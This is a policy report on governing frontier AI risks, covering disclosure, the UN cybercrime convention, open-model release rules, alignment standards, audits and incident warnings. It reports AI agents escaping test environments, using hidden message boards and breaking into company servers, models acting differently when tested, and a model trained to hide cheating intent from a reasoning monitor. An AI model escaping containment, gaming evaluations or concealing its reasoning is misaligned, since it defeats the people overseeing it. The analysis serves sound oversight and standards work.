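Anyone who finds a software flaw should normally tell the maker first, wait for a repair and publish the details later. But AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. A maker that receives 500 reports in a week needs to know which flaws to fix first, and a small volunteer project may not have the staff to read them all. Governments that support AI-assisted searches should therefore also pay for the repairs.

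Sharing the report with other governments is more delicate, because many of them have agencies that break into foreign computers. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within two days, often before a fix exists. A foreign company may reasonably fear that its report will reach people who will exploit the flaw. Until a fix is available, partners can limit the danger by sharing only the product's name, the urgency and the date the fix is due.

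Even the repair can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft was still right to publish the repair, since nobody could have been protected without it. But updates protect only those who install them, and AI can shorten the time people have to do so before an attack.

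Sharing findings is riskier in biology than in software, because a software maker can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. A list of sequences that evade screening would therefore help an attacker long after publication. Partners can decide how widely to share a finding by asking whether defenders or attackers could act on it first. It makes sense to tell many defenders if they can act within days, but only the people building the defence should have the details if it will take months.

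### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

An attacker may live in one country, rent a server in another and rob a bank in a third. Police in the bank's country then need records from the server's owner, who may delete them within weeks, while a formal request to a foreign court can take months. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is meant to address this problem. It requires each party to criminalise hacking and certain other acts, to staff a contact point 24 hours a day, and to be able to preserve electronic evidence quickly at another party's request.

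More than 60 states signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Its offences apply whatever tools an attacker uses, so they cover hacking with the help of AI.

Human rights groups and many technology companies oppose the convention, mainly because of its scope. States can ask one another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries that includes criticising the government or having a same-sex relationship, so a government could use the convention to ask for a dissident's messages. The objectors also argue that the safeguards leave too much to each country's own law, and that the hacking offences could expose honest security researchers to prosecution.

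The convention's supporters can point out that a state may refuse a request if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or sex. But refusing on the first ground is optional, so two governments that persecute the same group could help each other within the rules.

The wide scope that worries the objectors would also help police investigate possible biological attacks. Police looking into a suspicious DNA order may need to obtain the customer's emails from another country, and a convention limited to hacking wouldn't cover that request. A list of specific crimes, including preparing a biological attack, would have allowed this with much less danger to dissidents.

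States that share the objectors' concerns can use the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has roughly 80 parties. But Russia, China and India have not joined it, so it doesn't cover some of the countries from which attackers operate. A state that joins the UN convention should pass a law requiring officials to refuse requests about conduct that is legal at home, and should publish how many requests it receives and refuses each year, by country. It can do both without the other parties' consent.

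### Open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests, close an offender's account and correct a faulty safeguard for everyone at once. It loses these powers when it publishes the model's parameters. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the methods described earlier for making this difficult so far work only partly. Customer checks on the best models also become less useful once an open model can do the same things.

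Common release conditions would set out what a developer must do before it publishes parameters. They limit how a company distributes a model and leave it free to build one of any capability. Governments could agree on four:

- The developer tests the model as an attacker would use it, after deliberately retraining it to remove its refusals.
- It filters the most hazardous biological material out of the training data.
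- It offers the model through its own servers for a few months first, so that outsiders can find dangers while it can still withdraw access.
- It keeps the parameters private if the retrained model passes an agreed threshold for helping with mass-casualty weapons.

The threshold needs a fixed reference point. Developers often compare a new model with the open models already available and argue that it adds little. If each release is 10% more helpful to an attacker than the last, every one will look acceptable, but the tenth will be about 2.6 times as helpful as the original. Governments should instead compare what a person could do with each model to what they could do with the internet alone.

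States that rely on open models have strong reasons to distrust such conditions. They can run an open model on their own computers, keep citizens' data in the country and adapt the model to languages that foreign companies neglect. Nobody can switch it off in a political dispute, whereas access to closed models has already proved unreliable. They may also notice that release conditions would benefit companies that sell closed models, most of which are American. A health ministry that can't afford a commercial service may have no practical alternative to an open model.

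Open models also help defenders. Researchers can examine them without a company's permission, and a hospital can use one to search its own software for flaws without sending the code abroad.

Both sides have a good case, and the answer probably differs between biology and cybersecurity. Few users of a general-purpose model need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so most countries would lose little if it were filtered out. Hacking skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming, so a rule that kept them out of open models would also make those models worse at legitimate work. Governments could therefore start with conditions on biology and, for cybersecurity, rely on giving defenders a head start. The countries that host developers could win over dependent states by guaranteeing them access to a hosted model whenever the conditions delay an open one.

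The conditions would have to apply in both the United States and China, because a single release that doesn't meet them makes the model available everywhere. Chinese experts have shown some interest. The World Internet Conference's largely Chinese assessment calls for coordinated governance of open models to detect risks promptly and establish who is responsible. But it found relatively stable arrangements for data, supply chains and open-source systems in fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed, or at most seven. It counted these three subjects together, so even those seven may have no rule on when a developer can release a model.

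### Signs that controls are failing

Governments can test some controls directly by placing harmless but suspicious-looking DNA orders with suppliers at home and, with the host government's permission, abroad. If suppliers that failed one year fail again the next, the inspections have no consequences. Inspectors should also visit any supplier that reports no suspicious orders, because a working system should flag some innocent customers.

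Trade data can show whether stricter rules are moving business elsewhere. If orders fall in countries that screen them and rise in countries that don't, part of the risk may have moved too, although prices and the growth of local research could produce the same pattern. For cyberattacks, officials can compare how long operators take to install patches with how long attackers take to exploit the flaws. If attackers are usually faster, early access isn't helping enough. For open models, officials can measure how much work it takes to remove the safeguards from each new release.

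The number of attacks prevented can't be measured. A person who gives up after reading about screening leaves no record, and a supplier that refuses an order rarely learns what the customer intended. A period without attacks also doesn't prove much when attacks are rare. Ten years without a biological attack would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every three or four years.

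## Writing common alignment standards and getting them adopted

Governments can agree on alignment standards to reduce the danger that a model acts against its own developer's intentions, which screening customers and DNA orders does not address. The aim is for developers in every participating country to build and test their models with similar care. The wording of the standards matters a great deal, because compliance with the clauses that auditors can check most easily tends to be the weakest evidence of how a model will behave.

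### Five kinds of requirement

The table starts with the requirement that is easiest to check and ends with the hardest. The clauses are illustrations.

| Requirement | Sample clause | How an auditor would check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | Before release, the developer publishes how it trained the model, which tests it ran and what failures it found. | Compare the document with training records and test logs |
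| Risk-management process | Before training, the developer records which results would make it hold the model back, and who decides. | Trace a past decision through dated minutes and interview the people involved |
| Specified tests | The model refuses at least 95% of a random sample of 300 harmful requests. | Repeat the test with a fresh sample |
| Containment during development | A model that can carry out cyberattacks has no connection to outside networks during training and testing. | Try to reach an outside server from inside the test environment |
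| Demonstrated behaviour | In realistic tasks set by independent evaluators, the model stops when told to and reports truthfully what it did. | Set unfamiliar tasks that tempt the model to cheat, then compare its account with the logs |

A developer can satisfy the documentation clause by publishing an honest account of a badly aligned model. A developer that runs few tests will also have few failures to report. But complying takes little work, and auditors can't check much else without records. The clause is also politically easy. NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium but assigned one of the consortium's six task groups to work on documentation cards, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

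Many developers already have a risk-management process. Twelve had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the policies METR studied in its original 2024 report used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. A developer can comply without becoming safer by setting a threshold that no foreseeable model will reach, or by raising it when a model comes close. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that the number of companies with such policies more than doubled in 2025, but that nobody knew how well the policies worked in practice.

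The sample test clause resembles one that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote in 2024 for generative AI services. It is precise, so two auditors should reach the same verdict, but it is also easy to train for. A developer can teach a model to refuse requests phrased like those in the test, and the model may still answer when the wording changes slightly. The result also depends on how many attempts the test allows. The same experts reported that skilled attackers broke safeguards in about half of cases within ten attempts. If each attempt were equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, a single attempt would work only 6.7% of the time. In a test that allowed one attempt per request, the same safeguards would therefore hold about 93% of the time.

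Containment matters because a model can do harm before it is released. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists theft, misuse by insiders and harmful actions by the system itself. According to Inc. Russia (2026), AISI warned the British prime minister in a November 2026 letter that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release. An auditor can test a laboratory's network only if they know the laboratory exists. A developer could keep one facility compliant for inspections and do its riskiest training in another. It could also avoid the clause by classifying a model as incapable of cyberattacks.

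Governments care most about behaviour, but a developer can pass a behavioural test without making its model safer. It might train the model on tasks similar to the evaluators' until it behaves well only on those, or try several evaluators and publish the most favourable report. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests. An auditor may therefore need to check the model that produced the test results as well as the model being tested.

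### Why no test proves alignment

Engineers can prove that a bridge will hold because they know the load and how steel responds to it. Nobody has a comparable theory for large AI models or a unit for measuring their alignment. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls the science of measuring AI safety "still relatively immature".

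Part of the difficulty is that testing cannot easily rule out rare failures. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test tasks without deceiving its operator. At 95% confidence, its true rate of deception could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would deceive customers about 300 times a day if they gave it a million tasks daily. To show that the rate was below one in a million, evaluators would need about three million test runs without a deception.

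Even three million runs would be enough only if the test tasks resembled the tasks the model is given in use. They may not, because a model can recognise a test and behave differently, as agents did in the joint exercises. People will also use a successful model in ways no evaluator thought of, and a company may connect the model to tools after the test that give it new opportunities.

Results from today's models may not hold for later ones either. According to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026), AISI told the prime minister that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

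A certificate should therefore record which version of a model passed which test, with which tools, and should expire when any of these changes. It shouldn't call a model "aligned". Tests are worth requiring because they can disprove alignment. A regulator learns more from one clear case of a model sabotaging its operator's work than from thousands of clean runs.

### When a standard names a technique

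Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can have a second model read this text and flag any plan to cheat. The method is cheap and has caught real misbehaviour, so a committee might want to write it into a standard: "The developer monitors the written reasoning of every agent and investigates suspicious runs."

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' written reasoning had become harder to monitor. A developer subject to the clause could keep monitoring every run, as required, and still catch less each year.

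Training can cause this kind of decline. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning. A badly written standard could have a similar effect. If developers had to report how often the monitor flagged a model, they would have a reason to train the model to avoid being flagged.

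Specifying the result rather than the method is safer, because the standard would still make sense if developers stopped using models that reason in writing. A clause could require developers to plant 200 acts of sabotage in each new model's work and detect at least 90% of them by any method they like. A developer that caught 180 with one model but 120 with the next would fail the second test and have to find a better method. This clause is harder to audit, since someone has to judge whether the planted sabotage is realistic. It also tests only detection, which is one part of alignment.

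A standard can also prohibit practices that damage a useful technique. For example, as long as models' written reasoning remains informative, developers could agree not to train the models on the verdicts of the monitor that checks it. An auditor would have to inspect the training code to verify compliance.

### What existing texts require

Four widely used texts already cover some of what common alignment standards would cover. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter that applies to the most powerful models. The G7 published its code of conduct in October 2023, and since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected companies' reports on how they apply it. TC260 published version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation,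 came out in December 2023.

| | EU code of practice | G7 code and OECD reporting | China's framework 2.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | Report to the EU AI Office on each model | Public answers to a questionnaire | Recommended | Internal records |
| Risk-management process | Detailed; the developer sets its own risk levels | Recommended from design to use | Recommended, with grades of risk | Detailed |
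| Specified tests | Up-to-date evaluations, usually with outside evaluators | Adversarial testing, with no named tests | General advice; other Chinese standards specify tests | The organisation chooses |
| Containment during development | Security against theft and insiders | General security measures | General security measures | General security measures |
| Demonstrated behaviour | Evidence that risks, including loss of control, are acceptable | None | Principle of preventing loss of control | None |
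| Legal force | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | None | Guidance | Voluntary, with certificates |

All four deal with documentation and risk management. None sets a limit on how often a model may deceive its operator or ignore an instruction to stop. The easiest common standard to agree on would therefore cover the requirements least directly related to how a model behaves.

The EU code comes closest to an alignment standard, because it requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control and is backed by law. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must still show the AI Office by other means that it complies with the Act. Under the G7 code, a company that gives the OECD a vague answer may be embarrassed but faces no other penalty.

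An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation manages AI systematically, not that any particular model is safe. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 and was among the companies that reported autonomous hacking by their models in 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The certificate still has some value, because a company with orderly records may find and disclose such failures sooner, but a government would be wrong to accept it as proof that a company's models are contained.

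Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues compared ten safety principles for AI agents with the rules of the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. The principles include giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records that others can audit, and making sure that people can interrupt it. Some of these principles are good candidates for a first standard because developers already have compatible tools for them. Researchers are still working on methods for keeping large groups of agents stable, so a standard on that would be premature.

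### From a draft to a legal duty

Most standards start as voluntary expert advice. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which set out the technical practices that AISI thought developers needed most urgently. AISI hoped to turn them into best practice that could later inform formal standards, and said it did not want to impose requirements.

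A national body can then propose a draft to ISO and the IEC, two private organisations that run a joint subcommittee on AI. Each country has one vote. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) favours this route over going through the UN's telecommunications agency, which critics accuse of weak procedures and politically motivated proposals. Some large American companies have left the UN agency's standards work.

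The United States and China both take part in the joint subcommittee. At its meeting in April 2026, more than 35 national bodies considered a Singaporean proposal for standard ways of testing generative AI, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 35 participating members voted, nine could block a draft, but neither the United States nor China could block one alone.

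A finished standard is voluntary until a law makes it binding by referring to it. For example, Britain published a code of practice in 2018 for the security of smart devices such as doorbells and baby monitors, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a European standard in 2020. Australia then based compulsory rules on that standard. These rules took effect on 4 March 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026).

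AI security standards have started to develop in the same way. Britain published an AI security code in January 2025, and ETSI based a technical specification on it that spring. National standards bodies then voted to make the specification a full European standard, which ETSI published in January 2026. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from secure design to retirement. The standard addresses attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions, so it helps keep a model under its developer's control but sets no requirements for how the model itself must behave.

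Lawmakers have to decide whether to cite a particular edition of a standard or whichever edition is current. Citing a particular edition can leave obsolete tests in force for years, while citing the current one lets a private committee change the law without a vote in parliament. One compromise is to put the aims in the law and let a regulator approve each new set of tests. Any standard the law cites should also be free to read. ISO and the IEC charge for most of their standards, so a small developer or a critic may have to pay to find out what the law requires.

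Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires a government that regulates a product to base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. Peru used this rule in 2002 to win a case against the European Union, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species although an international standard allowed it for others too.

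The rule is less useful for AI than it looks. It applies only to goods, but a model that customers reach over the internet may count as a service. A government that loses a case can also stall the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019. A weak standard could even do harm, because a country that wanted stricter rules might have to defend them against a complaint that they go further than necessary. Governments that care about alignment should therefore help draft the standards, even if they expect to adopt stricter rules at home.

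### Audits and mutual recognition

Mutual recognition means one country accepts another's tests or certificates as its own. Without it, a developer that sells in ten countries might have to give ten teams of auditors access to its most sensitive systems. Each additional team adds to the risk of a leak, so recognition can improve security as well as save money.

Australia may become an early test of compulsory standards, though none of the proposals is law yet. In November 2026 its government proposed "Australian AI Standards" that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. A parliamentary committee then recommended placing evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. It suggested that developers that train models abroad could comply through the network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's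 AI Inquiry* (2026).

The suggestion is sensible for a country that hosts few frontier developers, but Australia would then depend on voluntary access, as AISI does. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to examine models among ten gaps in Britain's rules.

Recognition also gives developers a reason to seek the least demanding auditor. Suppose most countries' auditors find a serious defect 90% of the time, but one country's auditors find it only 30% of the time. If every country accepts every certificate, a developer that suspects a defect will go to the lenient country, and its chance of getting a defective model certified rises from 10% to 70%. Partners can guard against this by repeating a random sample of one another's audits and suspending recognition for a country whose auditors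 miss too many defects. They should also keep the right to test a model themselves if they have specific grounds for concern.

Auditors need to be independent of the developers they examine. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Developers could instead pay a fee to a public body, which would assign the auditor. Few people are qualified for this work, and many of them will have worked for a developer or will hope to, so the rules also need waiting periods before an auditor can join a developer.

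Governments could begin by accepting each other's test results while deciding for themselves whether those results are good enough. Country B would accept that a test took place in country A, under agreed conditions and with the stated result. This is easier to negotiate than accepting each other's verdicts, because the two countries don't have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

### The timing problem

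ISO lets its committees choose a target of 18, 24 or 36 months for a new standard, and about three years is usual. Recent estimates suggest that AI models' time horizon, the measure of task length described earlier, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in 36 months, a 512-fold increase. If models could manage one-hour tasks when a committee started work, their successors would be able to manage 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work, when the standard came out.

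| Time to write the standard | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |

The right-hand column uses the slower pace of 2019 to 2025. The large gap between the columns is a reason to treat 512 as an illustration. Nobody knows whether the current pace will last three years, and shortages of computing power or data could slow it. The measurements are also uncertain. The gap between METR's lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol equals about 18 months of progress at the faster pace, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

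A longer time horizon doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous or make every clause of a standard obsolete. A duty to record tests would make as much sense in three years as it does now. The tests become outdated fastest. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network, and a model broke into it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). If an ISO committee had started to standardise that test on the day AISI began building it, the committee would still have been at an early stage when the model broke in.

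Committees can put the lasting duties in the main text and the tests in a separate annex, which a group of institutes could update every few months. The annex needs its own rules, such as public notice and a short period for objections, or developers won't know what to prepare for. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, though a committee may start a revision at any time. Negotiators should write a review date into the text rather than rely on the committee to start one.

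Some routes are quicker. Britain's code on AI security became a European standard in about a year because ETSI started with a finished text. ISO and the IEC have a fast-track procedure that lets a member submit an existing standard directly for a vote. Further delays can follow publication. The smart-device rules began as a British code and took more than seven years to become a legal duty in Australia. While it waits for a law, a government can require its own suppliers to comply with a draft.

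### Who should write the rules

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write standards. The countries that signed the Seoul Declaration could move fastest and agree on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders might not accept the result. A group with both the United States and China would be slower and could work on procedures, such as incident response plans. A worldwide body would have the most legitimacy but would be the slowest and have the least expertise. These are informed judgments from 2024, when the American government was more willing to join common safety efforts.

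The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to start with a large group of countries. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). He hopes that leaders will agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026).

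10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for the compact. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be a force for good, kept away from people who would misuse it. Negotiators could turn disclosure and independent checks into clauses fairly quickly. Human control is among the hardest requirements to test because it concerns behaviour, and auditors cannot measure whether AI is a force for good.

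AISI was due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026. Britain has found some support. Its AI minister said in Delhi that Britain would develop technical standards with India, according to ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. The day before Burnham's UN speech, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Kenya, had called for common standards and a possible UN institution to set them. The leaders of the United States, China, France and Britain itself did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

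The most obvious obstacle is that President Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". His government also has a rival text, the "Carolina Principles", which advise governments to regulate AI sector by sector and not to create new regulators for it. Every G20 member, including Britain, China and Russia, endorsed them, and leaders were to adopt them formally in December, according to Eastland in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended this approach, saying governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm.

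The American position has a reasonable argument behind it. A premature standard can force everyone to use a poor method, as the example of written reasoning shows, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But Huang's distinction is less helpful now that containment failures have happened, with AI agents breaking into several organisations over the past year.

The two texts are also closer than the rhetoric suggests. The Carolina Principles encourage governments and companies to work together on vetting new technologies. A compact that relied on existing institutes to check a technical standard, without a new regulator, would be compatible with them. Washington might still not sign, and China would have to agree too. When asked whether Britain could bring the two countries together on supervising AI, Burnham said it "feels challenging" (Hornung, 2026, *Burnham: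 Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester*).

The European Union has something to gain from a common standard on containment, provided that the standard doesn't weaken the EU's own law. Its AI Act gives it stronger powers than most governments have, but the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and a model can escape from an American laboratory before anyone sells it in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, signed the 22 leaders' call, but her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

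Some governments would prefer to leave more room for national differences. At a meeting that President Macron organised in November, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, backed independent assessments and ways to interrupt their models. The French statement mentioned no deadline or penalties, and Japan's prime minister said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Different approaches are compatible with a common standard if the states accept the same evidence, but not if each wants its own tests.

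Britain would also be more persuasive if it required companies at home to meet the standards it is asking other countries to accept. It doesn't yet do so, because it has no law on the safety of frontier models.

### The scientists' letter on containment

On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They wanted developers to keep such models "air-gapped" (cut off from the internet and other outside networks) at first. They also called for an international body to write standards for alignment and for safer forms of containment that would allow some outside access, and to keep a register of containment failures.

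The proposal followed several escapes. In July, more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents left their test environments, communicated through hidden message boards and broke into servers of the software company Hugging Face, dpa-AFX reports. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, but acknowledged that ordinary precautions could have prevented some of the breaches, which they called "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

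Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures and doesn't see them as signs of an existential threat. Even so, his diagnosis supports part of the letter, because industries often use standards to prevent engineering failures. A rule about network connections works whether an agent escapes because of a misaligned goal or a careless configuration.

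A strict air-gapping rule would slow some work, because many agents are meant to use websites and other online services, and developers can't fully test them without a connection. It would not limit how capable a model may become. The scientists present air-gapping as a temporary default, so the design of its replacement matters. A standard could allow access in steps, for example to a fixed copy of the web first, then to a short list of approved sites, and to the open internet only after attempts to break out have failed.

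The letter leaves open who would inspect the laboratories and what would happen to a developer that refused. An international body could write the standard without the power to inspect or penalize developers, but national authorities would then have to enforce it. Two rival countries might accept this more readily than foreign inspectors, though each would know less about what the other does.

### Standards for people who disagree about values

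A broader objection is that no global standard can specify what an AI system should value, because countries disagree. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration complained of international codes that Chinese companies have influenced or that promote "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", as quoted in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The Chinese authorities expect models to respect "Socialist values". A clause that required models to be fair or harmless would hide these disagreements until someone tried to enforce it.

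A standard can require human control and honesty and leave most other values to national law. People with very different politics want an AI agent to stop when they tell it to, stay within the permissions they gave it and report accurately what it has done. Senior Chinese and Western scientists have endorsed a joint statement calling for a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power, launch cyberattacks on their own or deliberately underperform in tests. The scientists didn't speak for their governments, but their agreement shows that people can agree on control and honesty without settling their disputes over other values.

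The separation isn't perfect, because honesty becomes contentious when it covers public affairs. A full answer about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would break Chinese rules, but a model that denied them would fail any general test of honesty. A common standard would have to require honesty only in what a model tells its operators about its own actions, abilities and instructions. That leaves out much that matters to users, but it covers the deception that makes a model hard to control.

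A standard that requires AI systems to be controllable also has to address who should control them. A hospital in Kenya that uses an American model may want to be able to stop it, but not want the American developer or government to have the same power. The standard could require every system to have a named operator who can interrupt it, and leave the developer's powers to the contract between them. A controllable system will also follow a repressive government's instructions as reliably as a hospital's. Human rights groups can fairly object to a standard that certifies such a system as "safe", so the certificate should say only that the operator can control it. Export rules and human rights law would still have to govern what the operator does.

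## Warning other governments of AI incidents

Containment standards should make it rarer for an AI system to break into somebody else's network, but it will still happen. Whoever notices the problem then has to warn a national authority, which has to pass the warning to foreign officials who can act on it, and the warning can stall at any point along the way.

### What a warning channel needs

A government can't warn anyone about an incident that a company has kept to itself, so it first needs a domestic law that requires companies to report incidents. If the law covers only developers, the government won't learn of problems that only users see, such as a bank's AI agent sending customers' data to strangers. If it covers every business that uses AI, the authorities will get more reports than they can read. A reasonable compromise is to cover frontier developers and the operators of critical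 services, such as hospitals and power grids.

Neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU's code of practice obliges the authority that receives an incident report to warn a government on another continent. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent that only read a foreign agency's files would probably not count. Developers that sign the EU code promise a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American state broadcaster VOA that both the United States and China would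 need domestic reporting systems before they could warn each other.

The partners then have to agree on what counts as an incident. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. This covers a chatbot giving bad tax advice that costs someone money, but not near misses.

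Experts also differ on how serious an incident should be before one country tells another. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger gives an earlier warning, because an agent that only reads files at first may later delete them, but it will also cause more false alarms.

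The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, set a threshold without requiring anyone to measure the harm first. Officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). A version for AI might look like this:

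| Question | An agent reads a foreign health agency's files | Agents break into a software company and falsify logs | A chatbot gives bad tax advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the system enter or damage a network without permission? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has the developer lost control of it, or lost track of what it did? | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Could the same thing happen in other countries? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
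| Might a government mistake it for a deliberate attack? | Possibly | Yes | No |
| **Notify?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Any threshold will let through some trivial cases. Suppose a national office receives 1,000 reports a year and ten of them are serious. A rule that catches nine of those ten and lets through 5% of the rest will produce about 59 warnings, of which only about one in seven is serious. A partner government can cope with roughly one warning a week, but not if each one must go to a minister immediately. It would help to separate urgent warnings, which someone must answer at once, from ordinary ones that can wait until the next working day.

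Each country also needs a contact point staffed day and night. A cybersecurity agency usually has such a desk, while an AI safety institute knows more about models but may close at weekends. The agency could take the call and keep someone from the institute on standby. The duty officer needs permission to send a first warning without a minister's approval. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries, so the officer needs a rule for when to call them.

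The partners have to decide when the reporting deadline starts to run as well as how many hours to allow. If it runs from the incident itself, a company that doesn't yet know about the incident can't meet it. If it runs from when the company confirms the cause, the company can investigate for months without breaking the rule. It is better to start the clock when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, then give it 24 hours to tell its government and the government another 24 hours to tell its partners. The first message can leave most questions open.

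Confidentiality rules determine who may read a warning and what they may do with it. Cybersecurity teams already use colour labels to show who may read a message: red for named recipients only, amber for people in the recipient's organisation who need to know, green for the wider security community, and clear for everyone. The partners could adopt these labels, but they also have to decide whether the recipient may use a warning in a prosecution, a trade dispute or an intelligence operation.

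The last requirement is follow-up. The recipient confirms that the message arrived, searches its own systems and reports back, and the sender provides a fuller account within an agreed time. The two countries could investigate together, which would give both more confidence in the result. Alternatively, each could examine its own side and exchange findings, which rivals will probably prefer.

### A sample first notice

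The notice below is fictional. It fits on one page because it asks only for what an official might know on the first day.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Grade and number | Urgent, first notice, A-014 |
| Sender and recipient | Country A's incident desk to country B's |
| Time sent | 3 March, 09:40 UTC |
| What happened | On 1 March at about 22:15 UTC, an AI agent used a leaked password to enter a hospital booking system in B. It opened about 40 files. |
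| How we know | The developer found the connection in its logs on 2 March at 16:00 UTC and told us at 20:10. |
| System | An agent running an unreleased model, in a test |
| Is it still active? | The developer stopped all known copies on 2 March at 16:30. Two hours of logs are missing. |
| Cause | Unknown. We have not ruled out deliberate misuse by a person. |
| Known harm | Possible exposure of patients' data. No sign of changed or deleted files. |
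| What to look for | Connections from the two network addresses in the attached list |
| What we ask of you | Confirm receipt within four hours. Keep all access logs since 1 March. |
| Who may see this | Amber. You may tell the hospital's security staff. |
| Next report | 10 March, or earlier if we find another intrusion |
| Contact | Duty officer, by secure telephone, at any hour |

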